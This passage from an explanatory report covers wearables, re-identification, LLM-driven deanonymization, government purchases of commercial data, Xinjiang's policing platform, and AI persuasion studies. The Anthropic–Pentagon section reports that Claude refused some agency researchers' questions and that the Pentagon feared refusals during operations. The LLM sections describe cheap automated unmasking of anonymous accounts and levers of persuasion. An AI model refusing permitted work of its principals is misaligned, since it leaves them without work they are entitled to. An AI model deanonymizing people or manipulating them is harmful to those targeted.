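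If the company instead adds a Bluetooth receiver that detects the same phone, it gains nothing, even though the receiver is as accurate as the meter. When the person goes out without the phone, the Wi-Fi and the receiver are both wrong.

Erturk and colleagues found the same thing in real data. The table compares a model that used only the watch's raw pulse signal with one that also used the 27 hourly measures, which they call behavioural data. The first four rows give the AUC, and the last gives the share of variance explained.

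| What the model estimates | Pulse signal alone | With behavioural data |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.873 | 0.921 |
| Respiratory infection | 0.730 | 0.763 |
| Injury | 0.673 | 0.688 |
| Diabetes | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| Sleep duration | 0.110 | 0.601 |

The behavioural data made no difference for diabetes. They were most useful for sleep, because the watch records the raw pulse signal only a few times a day, while the hourly measures show long periods without movement. Pregnancy affects both the body and how people move, so the pulse and behavioural data each added information the other lacked.

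Low base rates limit the usefulness of even the best pregnancy prediction, as they did for sexual orientation. On the same bell-curve assumption, if 2% of wearers are pregnant and a cut-off catches 84% of them, roughly nine in ten of the people it flags would not be pregnant.

By the same reasoning, household sensors add most when they record what phones and social networks miss. Another record of someone's location adds little for a company that already has their phone's. A watch adds data about the body, which Likes and location reveal only indirectly. Meters, televisions and routers cover the hours people spend indoors, when a location record shows only "home". Sensors that keep running when the phone is in another room make the record more continuous, and they can cover household members who have no phone.

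### Why the picture stays incomplete

In practice, the data from these devices are incomplete. People take their watches off to charge them, and some of the measures Erturk and colleagues used are available only after an outdoor workout or a night's sleep. The researchers had to exclude weeks when people hardly wore the watch and fill the remaining gaps with the average across all participants. They also warn that their model may not work on data from other brands of watch.

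Differences between brands make it harder to combine data. The two televisions that Anselmi and colleagues tested captured the screen at different rates, sent the results on different schedules and used different companies' servers. To build one record of a home with an LG television, an Apple Watch and a Comcast router, a firm would need access to three separate systems and a way to tell that the records belonged to the same household.

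Buildings interfere with the measurements too. Comcast says that a home's size, layout and materials can limit the company's motion detector, and that the detector works only where the signal between the router and another device is strong. The company does not guarantee that the detector will work and tells customers to test it regularly.

Shared devices cause a different problem, because even a perfect reading may not show whose behavior it recorded. If a television plays cartoons at seven in the morning and crime dramas at ten at night, its log combines at least two people into one viewer. Meters and motion detectors have the same weakness. A company can try to tell household members apart using other data, such as whose phone was at home, but each step adds errors.

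Much of the data never leaves the device. A watch turns its raw movement signals into a step count, and a television sends fingerprints instead of pictures. This limits what else the company could learn later, since it cannot search footage it never received. Processing on the device offers less protection when the result is itself sensitive. A television's fingerprints are useful to advertisers because they reveal what the household watched, and a watch that inferred its wearer was pregnant would need to send only that fact to reveal the pregnancy.

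## Joining records and watching individuals

Someone who joins two companies' records can learn things that neither company knows. For example, combining a television maker's records of what a household watched with a phone network's records of where its members went can show who was at home during a particular program. The records can be matched using a shared identifier, such as an email address, or a combination of details that fits only one person. Such combinations are common, so deleting names from records protects people much less than it seems to.

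### How few details single someone out

Latanya Sweeney showed that a postcode, a date of birth and a sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recall in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. A rough calculation gives the same figure. Suppose 8,000 people live in a postcode and their ages are spread evenly over 80 years. There are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so most combinations have no resident at all. The chance that nobody else in the postcode shares a given person's combination is

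(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 0.87.

The close match is partly luck, since real postcodes vary a lot in size.

Places and times can single people out in the same way. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues used 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people in a European country, which gave each phone's nearest antenna by the hour. They drew a few points, each a place and an hour, at random from one person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the records ten times coarser reduced that share by only about a fifth.

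People are not much harder to single out in a larger group. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* reports that three location points singled out 98% of people in a group of 100,000 and 93% in a group of a million. Two points singled out 69% of the larger group. These figures depend on how often people use their phones and how the network is laid out. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that in phone records from Shenzhen, four points singled out only about 75% of people, and further points never raised the share much above 80%.

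Singling out a record does not reveal its owner's name. De Montjoye and colleagues singled out records in 2013 but named nobody, although *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes their result as identifying users "with an accuracy of 95%". Naming a user requires a second source that links a name to some of the same places and times. Such sources are easy to find, since people post dated photographs and most phones are at their owner's address overnight. The same article cites an estimate that home and work locations alone could identify up to 35% of a network's users.

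*Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes a case in which New York City published taxi trip data with poorly disguised taxi numbers. Photographers had taken pictures of celebrities getting into cabs, often with the cab's number visible, so anyone could match a picture to a trip and see where the celebrity went. To prevent this, whoever publishes a dataset would have to foresee every other record that people might later join to it.

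### From an anonymous account to a name

Until recently, joining records worked best on structured tables of places, dates or film ratings. Anonymous forum accounts consist of ordinary writing, and an investigator needed hours to link one to a person. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models with web access could make these links instead.

Researchers took data on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers and asked a model who each person was. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of its answers were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers also tried transcripts of interviews with scientists about their work, from which the publisher had removed some identifying details. They judged that the model identified nine of 33 scientists,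 but could not fully verify the matches.

People who link their real names to a forum account are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts. The 67% figure therefore does not apply to a careful whistleblower.

Their most alarming estimate is also the least well supported. They suggest that a model could still identify 9% of the people who have a match, with 90% of its answers correct, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. In a million accounts, that would mean nine correct answers and at most one wrong answer among the 999,900 accounts without a match. The researchers had tested only 5,000 such accounts, far too few to establish an error rate that low.

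The more solid result is that the models made an existing kind of search cheaper. They relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but they cost a few dollars or less per account, so investigators no longer need to reserve such searches for valuable targets.

### People who are not on the network

Leaving a social network doesn't remove what a person's friends reveal about them. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017), Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell claim that data from a person's contacts alone can give 95% of the predictive accuracy possible when the person's own posts are included. They studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each user mentioned most often.

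The 95% is the ratio of two limits on how accurately a person's next written word can be predicted, both estimated from entropy as in the movement studies. The estimated limit was 60.8% using the posts of an unlimited number of contacts, and adding the person's own posts raised it to 64.0%. The posts of eight or nine contacts were about as informative as the person's own.

Much of this predictability comes from the English language and the day's news. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the real contacts with unrelated users, the limit was still 51.2%. Real contacts add 9.6 points to that, and contacts plus the person's own history add 12.8. By that measure, contacts alone still supply 75% of the personal information.

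Next words are also a poor proxy for what people want to keep private, and everyone in the study was on Twitter. David Garcia's *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (2017) addresses the concern about non-users more directly. Using old data from the network Friendster, he found that contact lists shared by users would have let the company predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who had not joined better than chance. People who upload their address books tell the company whom their friends know, and the friends cannot withdraw that information.

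### From an app to a government agency

Phone location usually leaves an app in one of two ways. A data broker may pay the app's developer to include the broker's code, which sends the phone's location to the broker. The data may also leak through advertising auctions. When an app has space for an advertisement, it sends a request that typically includes the phone's advertising identifier and often its location. An exchange passes the request to many buyers so that they can decide what to bid. The losing bidders see the data too, and some keep it. In 2024 the FTC accused the broker Mobilewalla of collecting locations in this way.

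Brokers combine these pieces of data into a history for each phone and sell it to retailers, investors, contractors and governments. An advertising identifier doesn't include the owner's name, but the phone's location at night is usually enough to find it. In 2021 a Catholic news site, The Pillar, used commercial phone data to report that a senior American priest had used a gay dating app and visited gay bars, and he resigned.

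Government agencies buy a lot of personal data, although nobody outside government knows the full scale. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* lists the known cases involving the US military. Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Defense Intelligence Agency bought phone location data that included people in the United States. Several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes browsing histories. According to Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, Senator Ron Wyden also names the tax authority, the FBI and the border agency as buyers of phone location or browsing data.

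US agencies need a warrant to make a phone company hand over such records, but they say this requirement does not cover data they buy. A 2022 report for the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged that purchased data can reveal intimate details and that agencies could misuse it. The agencies defend the purchases by saying that the data help them track foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, and that anyone else with the money, including a hostile government, can buy the same records.

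### Did analysts' time protect people?

According to one argument, AI removes a limit on surveillance that used to protect most people. Governments have long held more records than their staff could read, so they had to choose whom to watch, but AI can read everything. David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), says that profiling millions of Americans was once "computationally impractical" and is now trivial.

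Watching people has historically taken a lot of labour. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor protesters and civil rights groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of some 16 million, and also needed an even larger number of informants.

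But computers removed part of this limit long before language models. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years, and programs such as Palantir's Gotham combined locations, calls and purchases to show someone's routine. These tools depend on tables with matching entries, such as the same phone number in two databases. Language models can also work through reports, transcripts and posts, and can answer a loosely worded question about everyone in a collection. Bader's claim is too strong for location data but about right for text.

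At $4 each, a price reported by Lermen and colleagues, one automated search for each of 330 million Americans would cost about $1.3 billion. If an analyst took four hours per person, the same work would occupy 660,000 people for a year. This comparison overstates what automated search can do, because most people have written much less online than the users in that study, and one search is not continuous monitoring. Still, a large state could afford $1.3 billion.

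AI does not give investigators the time to act on the results. If a system flagged 1% of Americans and each investigator could handle 100 cases a year, following up within a year would take 33,000 investigators. Many of the flags would be wrong. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated their chances of being right by 20% to 60%, and warns that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a flag more than for acting on a false one.

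A government can avoid this second bottleneck by choosing penalties that need no investigation. It can add someone to a watchlist, refuse a visa or order extra checks at the border in seconds, and the person may never learn why. Needing fewer staff also removes a less obvious protection, because any of the thousands of analysts in a large programme might refuse to take part or tell a journalist. Detaining large numbers of people still takes a large police force, so the argument is best read as saying that AI lets a government assess everyone and impose small penalties on many people with fewer staff.

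### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 this argument became the subject of a contract dispute. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had a $200 million contract with the US military, and Claude was already running on classified networks. The contract barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace these limits with permission for any lawful use.

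In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's support for using AI in lawful foreign intelligence, but argued that the law had not caught up with AI's capacity for domestic surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He wrote that AI could automatically assemble these records into "a comprehensive picture of any person’s life", and do this for everyone.

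Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways* (2026). The Pentagon also objected on principle to a supplier setting limits. Salcedo (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, quotes Parnell as saying that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, accused Amodei of wanting to personally control the military.

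The two sides meant different things by surveillance, so their positions conflict less than they appear to. The government does not count buying commercial records as mass domestic surveillance, so it could promise to obey the law and still have Claude analyse the purchased records of millions of Americans, which was the use Anthropic feared.

Press accounts suggest that the talks broke down over this point. Michael pushed for permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including locations and browsing histories, according to the *New York Times* reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under foreign intelligence law, and in return asked for a binding promise to leave commercial data on Americans alone. The Pentagon refused. In a leaked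 memo, which gives only Anthropic's side of a private negotiation, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI’s Pentagon deal as safety theater* reports.

Anthropic's line can also be criticised as too permissive. Foreign intelligence programmes collect Americans' communications too, as Just Security points out, so the material Anthropic offered to analyse would have included some of them.

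On 27 February, minutes after a deadline passed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same evening. OpenAI's first contract named only "private information", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on domestic surveillance through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which OpenAI quotes in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The wording comes close to what Anthropic had asked for, but it covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and the public cannot check how the Pentagon interprets those words. By May, the Pentagon had deals with eight companies for AI on classified networks.

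Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California blocked one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon argued there that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Claude had already refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. The majority found the Pentagon's concern reasonable and held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent.

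The second designation remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. News reports up to early December mention no decision. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Neither ruling settles whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse purchased data on Americans, and no public evidence shows that it has used Claude to do so.

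### Three ways watching gives power

Surveillance can deter people. Someone who believes that the police log who attends a meeting may stay at home. The log doesn't need to be very accurate, and it can have this effect even if nobody reads it. People who don't know about the surveillance aren't deterred, so a government that relies on deterrence has a reason to publicize the surveillance.

A government can also use records to punish selectively. If most people have broken some tax, traffic or residency rule, an official can choose a target first and then search for an offence. This requires no prediction, because the offence has already happened, but the records must be accurate enough to withstand a legal challenge, at least where courts are independent.

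Disrupting organised opposition early is the hardest of the three. The authorities must find out who is organising whom in time to stop them, so they need fresh data on contacts and movements. Just Security notes that an analyst could ask a language model who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against immigration raids or organise an anti-abortion rally. An authoritarian government can tolerate many wrong answers if it only plans to visit everyone on the list the night before the protest or rally.

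Research on China supports the idea that governments care most about people organising. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest. Where they had bought more, weather that usually favours protests led to fewer of them. The second study is better evidence that the technology works, although cameras usually arrive with more police.

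### Xinjiang

The best-documented use of joined records against a population is in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officers carried and had security specialists reverse-engineer it for the report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

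The app prompted officers to collect details on 36 types of people. It treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many services that get around censorship. Using an unusual amount of electricity or a phone registered to someone else could lead to an investigation. Much of the system seems to have run on simple rules, such as sending an alert when the person driving a car was not its registered owner.

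Such a rule does not estimate anyone's personality or forecast a crime. The platform was powerful because it joined many records under one identity number and the police could detain anyone it flagged. The Xinjiang case therefore does little to support the claim that accurate prediction gives a state control, but it is strong evidence that a state can do great harm without predicting accurately.

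According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to internment camps, which the government called education and training. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that the platform had flagged most of them for lawful behaviour. According to the list, one woman had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's.

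China's government called the leaked bulletin a fabrication and says its policies in Xinjiang prevent terrorism. The region had suffered deadly attacks in the preceding years. But the documents cannot show how many attacks the platform prevented, if any, or how many people the police would have detained without it. The campaign also took a great deal of labour, and Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 security jobs advertised in the region within a year. Most of the detailed evidence dates from 2016 to 2019, so it is much less clear how the platform works now.

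### Do people change their behaviour when watched?

Researchers use the term "chilling effect" for people avoiding lawful acts because someone may be watching. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed how much internet and phone data the agency collected, which let researchers compare people's behavior before and after the revelations.

Jonathon Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Readership had been rising, but it dropped sharply after the revelations and then kept declining. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries and found that people searched less for terms they might expect to get them into trouble with the US government.

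These records show what people did, which is better than asking them. But monthly totals don't show why people stopped reading. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and some readers may have moved to private browsing tools without reading any less. A single event also gives researchers only one before-and-after comparison, which measures the effect of a scandal. People who have lived with surveillance for years may have got used to it or already be avoiding sensitive subjects, and neither would show up as a sudden drop.

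Experiments can isolate the cause, but on a small scale. In a study of 255 Americans, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some participants of government surveillance, then asked everyone how willing they were to comment on a news post. The reminder made some people, but not all, less willing to comment when they thought others disagreed with them. The study also measured only what people said they would do.

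Stronger evidence of lasting harm comes from East Germany. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. For administrative reasons, the Stasi had recruited more informants on one side than the other. Decades later, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others and public institutions less. But informants were neighbours or colleagues, and being betrayed by one may damage trust in a way that a database does not. Overall, surveillance probably discourages some people from some lawful acts, but the evidence does not show how large the effect of commercial tracking or AI analysis would be.

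### What police and intelligence agencies gain

Investigators have good reasons to want these records. Matthew Ashby (2017) examined about 250,000 crimes on British railways and found that investigators judged camera footage useful in 29% of all cases, and in 65% of those where footage was available. Such records may be the only lead in a serious crime without witnesses, and they can also clear a suspect who was somewhere else.

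Surveillance programmes have differed in how useful they are for stopping terrorism. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, reviewed two in 2014. It found no case in which the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. But it judged that a programme aimed at the communications of particular foreigners abroad had been valuable.

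Base rates help explain the difference. Suppose 1,000 of 330 million people are planning an attack, and a system flags 90% of them and one in every 1,000 innocent people. It flags 900 plotters and about 330,000 others, so fewer than three in 1,000 of the people it flags are planning one. An investigation that starts from a known suspect or a known crime avoids most of this problem.

A few places and times can single a person out, which can also help detectives. Suppose a city has a million phones, and 2,000 were near the first of two burglaries and 2,000 near the second. If people moved independently, about four phones would have been near both by chance (2,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000), and the burglar's phone would bring the total to five. Detectives can check five people in a day. The other four, who might include a courier and a nurse on a late shift, would have to explain where they had been.

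## Whether knowing a person makes them easier to influence

An advertiser who knows for certain that someone will buy a tent next week may still have no way to profit from that knowledge, because the person would buy the tent without seeing an advertisement. An advertisement is worth its cost only if it changes what the person does.

### Predicting an act and changing it

In marketing, uplift is the probability that a person acts if they see an advertisement, minus the probability that they act if they don't. The same definition works for an argument, a phone call or a discount.

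Suppose one customer has a 90% chance of buying a brand of coffee, with or without an advertisement. Another has a 20% chance without the advertisement and a 35% chance with it. An advertiser who targets the customer most likely to buy picks the first and gains nothing, whereas targeting the second would raise the chance of a purchase by 15 percentage points.

The usual sales figures don't show how many sales an advertisement caused. If the advertiser reaches 1,000 customers of each kind, 900 in the first group and 350 in the second buy afterwards. A report that credits the advertisement with all of these sales makes the first campaign look more than twice as good, although it produced no extra sales and the second produced 150. Uplift can also be negative, as when a phone company's reminder to renew prompts a customer to look for a cheaper contract.

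Uplift is also much harder to estimate than the probability of a purchase. An advertiser can't observe what the same person would do both with and without the advertisement, so it has to compare groups. If 1% of people buy without the advertisement and 1.1% buy with it, a randomised test needs about 163,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing whether extraverts respond more than introverts takes four times as many people, even if the difference between them is as large as the average uplift.

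Personal data can help an advertiser choose whom to approach or what to say to them. Tailoring the message helps only if people respond differently to the same message. Suppose message A raises support for a policy by 6 points among introverts and 2 points among extraverts, and message B does the reverse. If half the population are introverts, sending everyone message A gains 4 points on average, and sending each person the more effective message gains 6. But a model whose predictions correlate with extraversion at 0.4, about the correlation for predictions from Facebook Likes, classifies only 63% of people correctly. Matching messages to its predictions gains 0.63 × 6 + 0.37 × 2 = 4.5 points, half a point more than sending everyone the same one.

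### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of influence in 2019. Persuasion gives someone reasons or incentives that they can weigh for themselves. Coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative, as when a blackmailer threatens to publish a person's browsing history. Manipulation is hidden, so the person usually does not know it is happening. It exploits a weakness in how they make decisions, such as tiredness, grief or a habit of accepting whatever option comes first.

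A message can be true and still be manipulative. A betting app might send a customer accurate odds at one in the morning, just after he has lost a week's wages, because the company's records show that he bets most heavily after a loss. Although he is free to ignore the message, it is manipulation under this definition because the company chose the moment when his judgement was weakest without telling him. The same message sent to every customer at noon would be ordinary advertising.

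To help a patient drink less, a clinic might text him at the hour when he usually buys a drink. If he asked for the reminders, the influence is open and supports a decision he made with a clear head. If the clinic worked out the hour from his phone without telling him, he might reasonably resent it, but the text still strengthens his judgement instead of exploiting its weakness.

It is less clear that manipulation has to be hidden. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes experiments with advertisements matched, or deliberately mismatched, to participants' openness. The matched advertisements kept an advantage even when people had been warned. Matching an advertisement to someone's openness need not exploit a weakness, but if an advertisement did exploit one, and worked just as well when labelled as targeted, it would be odd to say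 that the label had turned manipulation into persuasion. Concealment is therefore better treated as typical of manipulation than as essential to it.

These kinds of influence require different knowledge. A blackmailer needs one damaging fact but no model of the victim's personality. The betting company needs to know when a customer is vulnerable. Someone with a good argument may need to know very little about the listener. Nearly all the experiments described below test tailored persuasion, partly because exploiting people's weaknesses in a study would be unethical. They therefore provide little evidence about how well manipulation works.

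### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field test, three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used single Likes as a substitute. They searched the myPersonality data for pages whose fans were unusually introverted (such as "Stargate") or extraverted (such as "Making People Laugh"), and aimed the advertisements at people with those interests.

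The first campaign promoted a British beauty retailer to women, with some advertisements written for extraverts and others for introverts. The second promoted a crossword app, with some advertisements written for people high in openness and others for people low in openness. The table gives purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published counts.

| Campaign and audience | Matching advertisement | Other advertisement |
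|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

Women who saw the matching beauty advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw the other one, though no more likely to click. This amounts to about one extra sale for every 19,000 women reached.

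The 54% figure compares the matching advertisement with one written for the opposite personality, which an advertiser would have no reason to choose. A realistic alternative is to show everyone the single best advertisement. The advertisement for introverts sold to 13.6 women per 100,000 across both audiences, compared with 15.1 for matched advertisements, so matching raised sales by about 11%. For the crossword app, matching added nothing, because the advertisement written for people low in openness did much better than the other one with that group and at least as well with people high in openness.

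The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were somewhat introverted on average. The researchers replaced the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!" with a calmer message about winding down after a hard day, and installs rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. They needed to know only the average personality of the audience, not the profile of any individual. None of the campaigns included a group who saw no advertisement, so the researchers could not measure uplift.

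Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in 2018 that the groups were not comparable. Facebook's software looks for the people in the chosen audience who are most likely to respond to each advertisement, rather than showing it to a random sample, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different people. Suppose keen shoppers buy 2% of the time and everyone else 0.5%, whichever advertisement they see. If keen shoppers make up 60% of the people who see one advertisement and 40% of those who see the other, the sales rates will be 1.4% and 1.1%. The first will look 27% more effective although the two work equally well. Delivery was uneven in the crossword campaign, where one advertisement reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the other reached 8,926.

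*Reply to Eckles et al* agrees that such software can threaten field studies in general, but considers it unlikely to explain the campaigns' pattern of results, because it would have to favour the matching advertisement in most of the comparisons. That is possible, since the software may use data on early buyers to choose whom to target, and matching advertisements may get their early buyers sooner. The campaigns are reasonable evidence that the wording of an advertisement can suit some audiences better than others, but weak evidence about how much an advertiser gains by knowing people's personalities.

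### Cambridge Analytica

In 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Around 270,000 of them had installed a personality quiz app, which also collected data about their friends. The firm had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and boasted of holding psychological profiles of American voters.

Kosinski, who never worked for the firm, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that his latest research had confirmed that this kind of targeting is "not only possible but effective". But the campaigns in his study with Matz advertised cosmetics and games, and it is much easier to persuade someone to install a free app than to change their vote.

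Nobody has published a measurement of how many votes the firm changed, and what is known of its methods suggests that its claims were exaggerated. Its executives admitted in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles for Trump. The UK's data protection regulator examined the firm's records and reported in 2020 that the firm's models were probably much less accurate for new people than for the people whose data had been used to build them. This problem, called overfitting, is what testing on held-back data is meant to reveal. Some of the firm's staff had doubted that its methods worked as well as it told clients. There were also reports that a 2016 campaign had used psychological profiles to discourage some Americans from voting, but Matz and colleagues considered this uncertain.

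The firm may still have had an effect. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by about 78,000 votes in total, so 39,000 voters in the right places could have reversed the result by switching sides. That is about 0.3% of the votes cast in those states, an effect too small to detect without a very large experiment.

Before the 2020 US presidential election, researchers ran a large experiment on political advertising with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks, they removed political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen part of each group. They found no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. The presidential campaigns had aimed most of their advertisements at their own supporters, often to raise money, and many of these people would probably have voted for the candidate anyway.

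### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

A human campaign team can write a handful of versions of an advertisement, but a language model can write a different argument for every reader and answer their objections. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received information the participant had given on a form about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

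In the widely quoted result, GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who did not have them. Odds of 1.81 to 1 are a probability of 1.81/2.81, or 64%, so when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 64% of the time.

This comparison changes two things at once, the opponent and the information. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could be due to chance. Adding the facts raised them by a further 49% (1.812/1.219 = 1.49). The 95% confidence interval for this second difference runs from a 3% fall in the odds to a 128% rise (P = 0.07), so the results are consistent with the six facts making no difference and with their more than doubling the odds. The original article reported the difference as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04, but this was a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and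 colleagues corrected in an *Author Correction* in September 2026.

Human opponents who received the same facts did slightly worse than those who did not, although this could also be due to chance. The style of GPT-4's arguments, such as how analytical or emotional they were, hardly changed when it had the facts.

Studies of single written messages also disagree. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones, in seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, describe an experiment in which tailoring political messages to demographic details made them no more persuasive. They expected that an effect might still appear with stronger models or other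 methods.

Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, British participants rated how persuasive ten advertisements seemed. According to a meta-analysis cited in that paper, such ratings correlate at 0.41 with measures of people's attitudes or intentions, so an advertisement can seem convincing to someone without changing their mind.

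### Personal data compared with other ways to persuade

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured how much personal data add to persuasion. Its experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

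The researchers gave some models personal data in one of three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, into the model's instructions. The second was to train models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI. The third was to use a separate model, trained on the same details, to predict which of several possible replies would persuade the participant most. On average, these methods increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points, and none added more than 1 point. The table compares this with the other changes the researchers tested.

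| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a message written by it | 3.6 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal data | 0.4 |

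The average shift across the conditions was 9.4 points, so personal data contributed about a twentieth of it. But a model without a profile still gets information about the person during the conversation. If a participant says that she opposes a new railway because it would run past her house, the model can respond to that. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much knowing some facts in advance adds to whatever people reveal in about nine minutes, not the difference between knowing nothing about someone and knowing a lot.

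The same experiments suggest that personal data are more useful for deciding whom to talk to than for tailoring the arguments. Among participants who initially disagreed with the position, the average shift was 15.2 points instead of 9.4. A campaign that could find these people in advance would shift opinions further in each conversation than it could by tailoring its arguments. However, these people also have more room to move, and someone who goes from 10 to 25 on a 100-point scale still disagrees and may vote as before.

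### Out-arguing the experts

If general skill matters more than personal data, a good enough model should persuade strangers better than skilled people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of such conversations, by 5.9 points.

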